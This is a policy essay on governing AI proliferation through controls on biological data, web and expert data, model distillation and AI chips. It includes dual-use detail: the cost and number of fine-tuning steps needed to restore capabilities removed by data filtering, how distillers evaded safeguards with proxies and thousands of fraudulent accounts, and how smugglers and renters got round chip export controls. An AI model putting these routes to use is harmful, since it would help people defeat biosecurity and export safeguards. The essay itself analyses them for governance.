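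In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing documents about dangerous biology from the training data keeps language models from learning about it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch on 550 billion tokens (fragments of words), and filtered the data for some of them. A list of keywords flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small AI classifier then cleared the harmless ones. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training, and running the filters took less than 1% of the training compute. On the harder of two tests of knowledge related to biological weapons, the filtered models did no better than chance. They found no loss of performance on unrelated subjects.

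They then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on text about the removed topics. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use dangerous information they were given, such as a search result. O'Brien and colleagues think this gives an attacker limited help, because a person who can search for a passage can also read it.

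Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the cost of ten thousand steps at about $50 of rented chips, provided that the attacker already has suitable text. Getting the text may be harder, because the owners of the collection that O'Brien's team used share it only with people who register.

### Refilling the gap

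Two later experiments measured how easily biological models recover. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned a version of Evo 2 on a group of closely related viruses but held back one species as a test. After 50 steps, which took 0.72 hours on a single high-end chip, the model predicted the held-back species' DNA as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. An attacker would therefore not need data on every species.

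The model recovered much less when Wei and colleagues held back a whole genus, the next wider grouping. In one family of viruses, 1,000 training steps improved its predictions by about 20%, but they were still worse than its predictions on harmless DNA. In another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

They also asked the model to rank mutations in human viruses by their effect and compared its rankings with laboratory measurements. A perfect match would score 1. The model scored 0.034 before fine-tuning and 0.164 after 28.9 chip-hours, which would cost about $116 at the price Maiwald and colleagues assume. A comparable model trained on unfiltered data had a similar score. But 0.164 is a weak correlation, so the gap closed partly because the unfiltered model also did poorly.

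Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both on all the data and with various sets of viral proteins removed, to compare each filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. On the same kind of ranking test, unfiltered models gained 0.196 on viral proteins between the smallest size and the largest, while models trained without any viral proteins gained only 0.071. The two groups improved equally on all other proteins.

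Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost capability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 chip-hours and cost $47 to $79. That model was 4.6 times the size of the next largest and needed three to six times as much compute. If the price kept growing in proportion to size, fine-tuning a model a hundred times larger would cost only about $8,000.

An attacker can't do without the data. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, the models got worse at those families and stayed about as good at the others, so a model seems to need examples from a family to become good at it. They conclude that controlling the data, or access to the models, may work where filtering alone doesn't. Two of them, Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook, also helped write a proposal to control such data. The team trained each model only once, on a single design, and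 tested skill with viral proteins, which is far short of the ability to make a weapon. Still, the experiments consistently suggest that filtering one model achieves little if the missing data is free online.

Also, not all developers filter their training data. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* describes LucaVirus, a language model built specifically for viruses.

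### Five levels for pathogen data

The proposal to control access to the most dangerous biological data came out of a conference marking fifty years since the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, and more than 100 researchers endorsed such controls afterwards. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, argues for these controls. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest technical version, which sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from it.

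| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main conditions of access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, logs of who used the data, caps on download volume |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics change hosts, survive outdoors or escape detection | Proof of identity, hardware keys, hidden marks in the data |
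| BDL-3 | What makes viruses likely to infect people more transmissible, more harmful or harder to treat | Approval of each use, work inside a secure facility |
| BDL-4 | How to make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Advance screening of users, the strictest monitoring |

The secure facilities are "trusted research environments", which health researchers already use for patient records, as with OpenSAFELY in England. Scientists send their code to the data, the code runs on isolated computers, and staff check the results before releasing them. For the most hazardous data, Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop users from taking away the weights of any model they trained there. Nobody has yet run a large AI training job this way, and Bloomfield's group expects it would need special computing clusters.

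Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would apply to private laboratories as well as those with government grants. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, get an answer within a guaranteed time, and be able to appeal. The rules would cover only new data because, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) explains, nobody can recall data once it is on the open web.

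The amount of research this would restrict is disputed. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* estimates that about 1% of biological data would be restricted. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) warned that restricting "large swaths" of biological data would probably hinder research and be impractical. The two positions are compatible if the 1% estimate is right. But BDL-1 includes ordinary genome sequences of any virus that infects an animal or plant, and many virologists, doctors and plant breeders work with those sequences.

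A harder objection is that the controls could slow the response at the start of an outbreak, before anyone is sure that it is one. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have affected the first weeks of that pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any disease causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the new virus's genome nineteen days before the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, and Moderna settled on a vaccine design within two days of publication. To avoid a delay under the proposal, someone would have needed to lift the restrictions by 11 January, when China had reported a few dozen cases. The genome would probably have been BDL-1, so researchers would have had to register but would not have been refused access. Measurements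 of how the virus binds to human cells would have fallen under tighter rules.

The levels also depend on the assumption that a model can't learn what makes a virus dangerous from its genome alone. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that several models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences, without laboratory measurements. If that approach keeps improving, the controls would miss much of the danger, because the genomes of most known viruses are public.

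In the United States, a law that stopped privately funded scientists from posting their own measurements would raise the same First Amendment problem as a ban on publishing AI methods. Conditions on government grants are easier to defend, but they would not cover the companies the Board is meant to reach. Other countries would have to adopt similar rules, since a laboratory anywhere could post the same measurements.

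### Web text and who can still collect it

By contrast, almost all the text that trains general language models has been public for years. Website owners have nevertheless begun to restrict access. Many use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers, or automated visitors, they don't want, but compliance is voluntary. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, checked the sites behind C4, a widely used collection of web text. It found that in the year to 2024, owners had put about 5% of all the text off limits to AI crawlers, and 28% of the text from the most important and best-maintained sites. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of websites, started blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

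None of this affects copies that already exist. C4 dates from 2019, and anyone can still download it. The nonprofit Common Crawl has been archiving the web since 2008. A new developer can therefore get much the same older text as OpenAI did, but has more trouble getting this year's news, discussions and code.

Large companies can license data that they can't crawl. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts, more than ten times what DeepSeek reported spending on compute for its final training run. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. A start-up that could afford to train a good model might not be able to afford either license.

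Copyright law raises the price of data further. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train models on books it had bought and scanned, but had no right to build a library from millions of pirated copies. In September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. It did not have to withdraw any model. The company raised $13 billion from investors the same month, so it could afford a settlement that would have put most of its smaller competitors out of business.

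These barriers give only limited help to a government that wants few developers to have advanced AI. They most restrict small developers who follow the rules, such as university groups, and hardly affect anyone willing to ignore robots.txt. They are also hard to apply across borders. Japanese law, for example, allows developers to train on copyrighted works without permission in most cases, and an American publisher can do little against a Chinese company that has no assets in the United States.

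Developers may also need less new web text than they used to. If Epoch AI is right that much recent progress came from better data, including text that models generate, a developer with a good model can produce some of its own training data.

### Expert data and the companies that sell it

Once developers have used most of the good public text, they pay for new data. Doctors, lawyers and programmers write difficult problems, example answers and grading checklists. Vendors also build training environments, simulated workplaces where a model can practice. An environment might imitate an accounting program and include a list of tasks and software that checks whether the model did them correctly. According to a 2025 report by The Information, Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year.

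The training problems that AI laboratories buy from vendors are private and expensive to reproduce, so in principle they are easy to keep scarce. But the laboratories buy from the same vendors. Even if a contract forbids a vendor to resell one customer's problems, the vendor's staff still learn what makes a good problem and use that experience with the next customer. A rival that knew what a laboratory was ordering would also know which skills it was trying to teach, and perhaps how it graded them.

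Customers take this seriously. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, then one of the largest vendors, for about $14 billion. Google and OpenAI, which had been customers, moved to cut back their work with it. Presumably they had accepted that Scale also worked for Meta, but objected to Meta owning almost half of it.

A 2026 breach at another vendor, Mercor, showed how much one supplier can expose. Mercor recruits experts in fields from medicine to literature and supplies data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). In late March someone inserted malware into versions of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that thousands of firms used. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) confirms that it was one of them. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility, according to the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack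 on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026).

After a data breach, Meta suspended its work with Mercor. OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, and a class action followed on behalf of more than 40,000 people. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) says the thieves may have gained access to information that included the methods behind leading language models. There is no public evidence that a competing developer obtained or used the material, and the laboratories can still use their own copies.

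When laboratories share a vendor, one breach can expose all of their data. Suppose five laboratories each have a 10% chance a year of losing their expert data. If the thefts are independent, the chance that all five lose it in the same year is one in 100,000. If all five use one vendor with a 10% chance of a breach that exposes everything, the chance is 10%. Collecting the data in-house would avoid this shared risk, but few laboratories want to employ thousands of part-time lawyers and doctors.

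### Copying a model through its answers

A developer that can't buy expert answers can get them from somebody else's model through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. If a company owns both models, the student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word. An outsider usually sees only the text of the answers, so its student needs more examples to learn as much.

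Leading laboratories routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). For its R1 release, DeepSeek fine-tuned an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples that R1 had produced. The resulting model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8%.

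Distillation can save a company a great deal of money. At hypothetical prices of $100 for an expert's worked solution and five cents for a model's answer, 150,000 examples would cost $15 million from experts and $7,500 from the model. But a company that relies on distillation has to wait for each new teacher model.

In February 2026 two American companies accused Chinese rivals of doing this without permission. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distill American models, and that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had evaded OpenAI's restrictions by sending requests through third parties. Less than two weeks later Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce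 in a few weeks, so a simple limit on each account's use would not have caught them.

AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* reports more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. DeepSeek's questions were mainly about reasoning, while the other two concentrated on coding and using software tools.

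### What the accusations prove

Outsiders can't check these numbers, because only Anthropic has the records. Even if they are exactly right, they don't show how much the Chinese models gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are modest next to the 800,000 examples in its own demonstration, while MiniMax's 13 million are about sixteen times that 800,000. This is probably a better comparison than total training data, because developers use such examples late in training, when much smaller amounts matter. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 come to 0.3 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the 14.8 trillion on which it reported training its V3 model.

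DeepSeek has denied the earlier version of the charge. Its researchers told reviewers of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They added that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1 might have picked up some of their knowledge indirectly. If so, some distillation happens without fraudulent accounts, and no company can stop it after its customers have posted millions of answers online.

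Lichtenberg (2026) places Anthropic's accusation in a long debate over where standard industry practice ends and fraud begins. Critics quickly noted that Anthropic had just paid $1.5 billion over pirated books. The two cases differ in law. The US Copyright Office does not register material written solely by a machine, so AI companies mainly rely on terms of service that forbid customers to use answers to build competing models. Breach of contract is a weaker charge than theft, and an American company would struggle to enforce its terms in a Chinese court. Using false identities and proxies to get around a ban on Chinese customers is harder to defend as normal practice.

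Companies have mostly responded by changing what they sell and to whom. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of o1 and later models, which makes their answers less useful for training other models. In 2025 it began requiring organizations to verify their identity before using some of its advanced models through its programming interface. The same year, Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. Anthropic also says it has built software that looks for patterns typical of distillation. These measures also affect honest customers, who may want to see a model's reasoning or may be wrongly flagged.

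The US government has done less. A House committee concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek had very probably distilled American models. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused organizations based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and told federal agencies that the government would share information with American developers. Sharing helps because when one company closes a network of false accounts, the network can move to another company. The June 2026 order that cut off foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models would have stopped distillation by anyone who obeyed it, but it also stopped every other use by foreign nationals.

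It is hard for a company to prevent distillation without giving up the sales that pay for its models. It can slow distillation down, and can probably keep others from copying its newest abilities for some months by using a model only internally. A small group gains less from distillation than a large laboratory, because it still needs a decent model to start from, though open-weight models now supply one.

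### The bulk data rule

The broadest American control on data, a Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025, has little to do with AI laboratories. It limits the transfer of Americans' sensitive personal data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and to people and companies under their control. It bans bulk sales of such data and requires specified security measures for employment, vendor and investment agreements that would give these parties access.

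The threshold for bulk depends on the type of data. The rule applies to the genomes of more than 100 people, the precise locations of more than 1,000 devices, or the health records of more than 10,000 patients, counted over a year. It covers anonymized and encrypted data too.

The rule is mainly concerned with spying and blackmail, although the presidential order behind it also mentions the use of bulk data to improve AI. The thresholds reflect that priority, since a hundred genomes could expose a hundred people but would teach an AI model very little. A company can still give a Chinese partner an enormous dataset about machinery or chemistry, because such data doesn't concern individuals. The rule even excludes data on pathogens found within human samples, so it would not substitute for the proposed biosecurity levels.

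Like export law, it exempts data that is already lawfully public. It also exempts most federally funded research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, closed part of the gap left by the research exemption in April 2025, when it barred institutions in the listed countries from its restricted databases.

Sales of data leave records, as investments do, so the rule is probably easier to enforce than one on ideas. It can do only so much to hold back Chinese AI, because China already has a lot of data, including the health records of 1.4 billion people. China also restricts the export of its own genetic data.

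### Why timing matters most

Data is in one way easier to keep scarce than algorithmic insights. News that a better training method exists can help a rival rediscover it, but a rival who hears that a laboratory has measured 10,000 mutations in a virus learns almost nothing about the results. To reproduce them, it needs the virus, equipment and staff to repeat the experiments. A guarded dataset can therefore stay scarce for years, until someone copies it, repeats the work or trains a model that doesn't need it.

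A dataset is easier than skill to copy completely, and the copying cannot be undone. As with an algorithmic insight, the risk of release grows with the number of holders. If 100 laboratories each have a copy, and each would leak or post it once a century on average, the average wait for the first release is about a year. If one equally careful trusted research environment holds the only copy, the average wait is a century. Real facilities are surely less reliable, and a central copy attracts more thieves, but reducing the number of copies matters more than making each holder somewhat more careful.

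Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of the scientists behind the biosecurity levels, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access to dangerous data, but that nobody should post it where no one can track who downloads it. Funders and journals now encourage sharing. Since 2023 the NIH has required the researchers it funds to plan how they will share their data, and journals often ask researchers to deposit data publicly before publishing a paper. Controls that begin at publication therefore come too late, so Bloomfield and colleagues want researchers to classify an experiment's data before collecting it.

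## How these levers compare with control of AI chips

Governments that want to slow the spread of AI can also restrict the chips it runs on, so any control on knowledge, people or data has to be compared with chip controls. Sastry and colleagues' 2024 paper is the best-known argument for governing AI through compute. It predates most of the evidence on American chip controls, which is more mixed than the theory suggests.

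### Four properties of chips

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI because it can be detected, withheld and measured, and because few suppliers make it.

Large collections of chips are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, an AI chip Nvidia released in 2022, draws more than 25 megawatts, and its building needs permits and cooling. Chips are also excludable, since whoever holds them can disconnect a user, including a hacker, at any time, and quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Their supply is concentrated in a few companies. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data center processors.

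Some compare chips to uranium, which a country needs for a bomb however good its physicists are. The comparison is imperfect because data centers also do a great deal of ordinary work. A satellite photo can show a data center, but not whether its chips are training a language model or forecasting the weather.

Sastry and colleagues scored the other inputs on the same four properties, using "algorithms" for insights and "talent" for people. The table gives their scores, with reasons that also draw on later cases.

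| Property | AI chips | Algorithmic insights | People | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High: big clusters need power, cooling and permits | Low: a team can use a stolen idea without anyone outside noticing | Medium: papers and employers reveal who works where, but not what they know | Low: copying leaves little trace |
| Excludable | High: the holder can cut off a user | Low: nobody can take back a published idea | Medium: visas and contracts delay people, who can often go elsewhere | Medium: an owner can guard private data but not recall public data |
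| Quantifiable | High: inspectors can count chips and add up their speed | Medium: analysts can estimate how much compute an insight saves, but they disagree widely | Low: citation counts are a poor guide to skill | Medium: size is easy to measure, usefulness is not |
| Few suppliers | High: one or two companies dominate several steps | Medium: a few companies lead, but universities and open developers also make discoveries | Medium: few people have run the largest training runs, but millions know some AI | Low: almost everyone produces text, images or code |

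Each score describes a whole category, but some members of a category are much easier to control than others. Only a few laboratories can measure how mutations change a dangerous virus, so that data would score high on the last row. An unpublished training recipe in a well-guarded company is more excludable than an idea that students learn in class. Governments also face limits when controlling people that they do not face when controlling chips. Sastry and colleagues say that privacy and freedom of thought and association rightly restrict how far a state can govern talent.

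Even where scores are high, a government may use its power badly, or others may get around its controls. The scores for insights and people partly reflect decades of failed attempts to control them, so a fair comparison has to include the results of US attempts to control chips.

### Smuggling

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the restriction to companies based in Macau or any country under an American arms embargo, and to their foreign subsidiaries (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*).

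Restricted chips still reached China. The think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for them on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considered the sellers' numbers unreliable. Its median estimate for all smuggling in 2024 was 140,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100.) The median would be about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the low end could be right only if almost all smuggling has come to light.

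Chip smugglers mostly use ordinary fraud. In October 2026 authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), he allegedly told manufacturers that his customers were in Malaysia and Singapore, where exports needed no license, and then had freight companies send the servers on to China. The indictment cites an order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million that went to Kuala Lumpur and then, according to a co-conspirator, to China.

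In a bigger case, prosecutors charged the co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in March. He pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. He and others allegedly sold about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Bangkok and shipped them to China. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, the group used a hair dryer to peel labels off real servers and stuck them on dummies for inspectors to find. Officials said Nvidia should have noticed that the buyer lacked the 100 megawatts of data center space it would have needed. Nvidia answered that a start-up's growth plan is not a warning sign.

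These cases show that chips are less excludable in practice than Sastry and colleagues' score implies, but also that officials can still detect chips that get past the controls. The officials' complaint rests on a simple calculation of power per server, and nobody can do a similar calculation for a start-up that has hired an engineer who knows many training methods. Trade records help as well. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs offices don't record training recipes, so nobody can say within a factor of five how many have reached China.

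Prosecutors have been about as slow to act on chip smuggling as they were on Linwei Ding's files. They say Lui's shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, so the servers had probably been running for two years when he was arrested. The Justice and Commerce departments count 17 people charged in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. That is a small number for a trade that may have moved hundreds of thousands of chips. Unlike someone who steals methods, though, a smuggler has to start again for each new cluster.

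### Policy on sales to China

The US government has also deliberately allowed some chip sales to China. In December 2025, after meeting President Xi Jinping, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has about the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory, and was one generation behind Nvidia's best chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications. Exports of a chip to China could not exceed half the volume shipped to American customers, buyers had to screen their own users, and an American laboratory had to test every shipment.

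The think tank IFP (2026) calculated that the rule could allow up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power that Chinese factories could produce in the year. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May the bureau had approved 879,868 chips for Chinese companies or their affiliates, out of more than 3.4 million requested. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon says have ties to the Chinese military. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people as saying that Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

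The approvals cover more chips than Epoch AI's median estimate of everything smuggled through 2025, but not all the approved chips have been delivered. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of H200s and related chips to China for the quarter ending 25 October, then said in November that it had stopped shipping them, but didn't explain why. Beijing had meanwhile restricted imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The sales figure and the chip count are hard to reconcile. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all the chips in Hong Kong, each would have cost $4,000, while the servers in Lui's order cost about $35,000 a chip if each held the usual eight. Either Nvidia recorded most of those sales in other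 quarters or the count is too high.

Chip controls last only as long as the policy behind them, and American policy has changed direction about once a year since 2022. Loosening the controls does less lasting damage than publishing a method, because a later government can tighten them again and chips already sold become obsolete after several years.

### Renting chips abroad

A company that can't buy a chip can rent time on one in another country. The 2023 rule barred exports of chips "for an entity" based in China, but it didn't specify whether that covered a data center in Malaysia renting computers to a Chinese customer. The export control bureau had previously advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became leading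 importers of American AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this largely to demand from China, some of it from renters and some probably from smugglers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect in November, is meant to close the gap. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center, anywhere, that gives large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other listed countries. It also requires licenses for chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a license. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the rule can even reach chips that left the United States years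 ago if their owner starts renting them to a Chinese company. A government could not restrict a method in this way after allowing a company to export it.

The rule applies only above a threshold of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 750 of them running at 40% of peak speed would need about five months for that training. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips to train a model with as much compute as R1 without anyone needing a license. It could perhaps rent the same amount again elsewhere, because the rule adds up capacity only within a data center or between linked ones.

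The rule may also face a challenge in court. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it doubted that existing law gave it the power it now claims to have had all along.

Despite the smuggling, the sales and the rentals, China remains short of chips. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips, less than any of the largest American cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, which would raise it to about 8% if they make up a third of China's total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates, of 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, that include rented foreign chips or aim to capture all demand.

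The controls don't explain all of the gap, because American companies have spent enormous sums on data centers and Beijing has turned away some of the chips it could have had. But the chip shortage is measurable and has lasted four years, and no control on insights has been shown to do as much.

### How fast a fixed limit loses its meaning

Better algorithms erode limits on compute even when nobody smuggles a single chip. Suppose today's best model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and governments agree to ban any training run above 10²⁴, a hundred times less. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a run at the limit matches today's best model after

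years = log(100) / log(*g*)

The answer depends heavily on *g*, so the disagreement over its value matters a lot. The last column of the table shows the case of a group that hides 16 H100s, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025, and runs them for a year at 40% of their peak speed. That comes to about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, 1/500 of the compute used to train today's best model.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Source of the rate | How uncertain it is | Years until a run 100 times smaller matches today's best | Years until 16 hidden chips could do it in a one-year run |
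|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which Barnett uses | Its 95% interval is about 1.8× to 5.3× | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 6× | The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | At the top of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 16× | The lower of two estimates in a MIRI post | Depends on the method of averaging | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 60× | The higher estimate in the same post | Above the 80% interval of 2× to 50× that Epoch AI gives | 1.1 | 1.5 |

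Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold growth a year gives exactly two years for the run at the limit, with an interval of 1.2 to 6.6 years. To keep the same capability out of reach, governments would have to lower the limit as fast as efficiency grows. After three years at threefold growth, the limit would be about 4 × 10²² FLOP. At sixtyfold growth, it would be below 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is less than the experiments behind the original transformer used and too low for any inspector to enforce.

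The fastest rates may not apply under a strict limit. Estimates of how quickly small models catch up may partly reflect distillation, which requires access to a larger model. If most past gains came from changes that work best at large scale, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found, runs below the limit would improve more slowly than the headline rate. A limit would also slow the research that makes training more efficient, by an amount that depends on how many chips researchers need to discover a new method.

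### How much compute an invention takes

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tried to measure this directly. He listed 36 innovations that the developers of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had used in pretraining, the first and largest phase of training. For each one, he added up the compute for all the experiments reported in the original paper and worked out how powerful the researchers' hardware was.

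The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do that in just over a day. Other innovations needed many chips but hardly any running time. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's memory over many processors, needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s, but its experiments used a negligible number of operations. Nine of the 36 innovations were like this, mostly because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could check the result without training a whole model.

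Barnett then asked how many innovations researchers could still have developed under a limit on compute. With no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, they could have developed about half. A limit of eight H100s per group gives about the same result. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states, which already have enough chips for this kind of research.

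Barnett's count misses some of the compute used, because published papers seldom mention failed experiments. Later teams may also have needed far more compute to show that an innovation still worked in a very large model, and he mostly counts the first paper. But researchers with fewer chips would probably use less compute, by running smaller tests and stopping unpromising ones sooner. Barnett also had no access to the secret methods of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and he left out the later stages of training, where reasoning models such as R1 get much of their ability.

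His method also counts a minor adjustment and the transformer as one innovation each, so half of the innovations might account for much more or much less than half of the progress. The transformer is among those that would have survived either limit.

Among innovations that needed a meaningful number of operations, the number required also grew about 2.5 times a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), much faster than chips got cheaper. If the trend continues to 2028, the typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. A limit of eight chips would then stop far more research than it would have in the past, unless researchers found ways to test their ideas with less compute.

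### Whether researchers feel short of chips or of people

In a CSET survey of AI researchers, more respondents said talent was important to the success of their projects than said the same of compute, and more would have spent extra money on talent. CSET published the survey in 2023, before the largest companies' spending on AI chips reached its current scale.

University researchers spent less on compute than industry researchers but reported using similar amounts of hardware, and both groups were about equally worried that a lack of compute would keep them from making meaningful contributions. Academics more often said their needs were growing faster than their access, but most did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for a company. CSET concluded that compute is not an all-purpose lever and that restricting it might hold back some kinds of AI research much more than others.

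The survey result fits Barnett's finding that many ideas need few chips, though both leave out most of the work at the largest scale. Chip controls would do little to slow a rival's research in general but much more to slow its biggest training runs, where compute is most clearly the limit. The survey is also weak evidence about 2026, because companies now use chips to run AI agents that write code and conduct experiments. Being able to hand work to hundreds of agents gives a researcher a reason to want chips, and few respondents had that reason at the time.

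### Do controls on chips and knowledge reinforce each other?

A rival's effective compute is roughly the number of operations it can run multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Suppose chip controls leave a rival with a third of the leader's compute, and secrecy keeps it six months behind on algorithms whose efficiency triples each year. The rival is then behind by a factor of 3 in compute and 1.7 in algorithms, or 5.2 overall. The gap falls to 3 if the secrets leak and to 1.7 if the chip controls fail. Each control widens the gap by the same factor whether or not the other works.

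The main argument that these levers and chip controls depend on each other is that leaked know-how undoes chip controls. Muon, the training rule that Moonshot published, needs about half as much compute as the standard one. For a country with 2.7 million H100-equivalents, using such a technique in training is like having another 2.7 million. That is four times Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China through 2025. The comparison overstates the effect somewhat, because China uses many of its chips to run models rather than train them, and the leading country also gains from a published technique. Still, a government that pursues smugglers but ignores how training methods spread could lose more from one paper than from all the smuggling.

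For this reason, MIRI's draft treaty combines its ban on some research with limits on training. The treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of runs above 10²² FLOP. Limits on chips also slow discovery, because researchers who can't test a method at scale may not learn whether it works. If Barnett's trend continues, these tests will need more chips every year.

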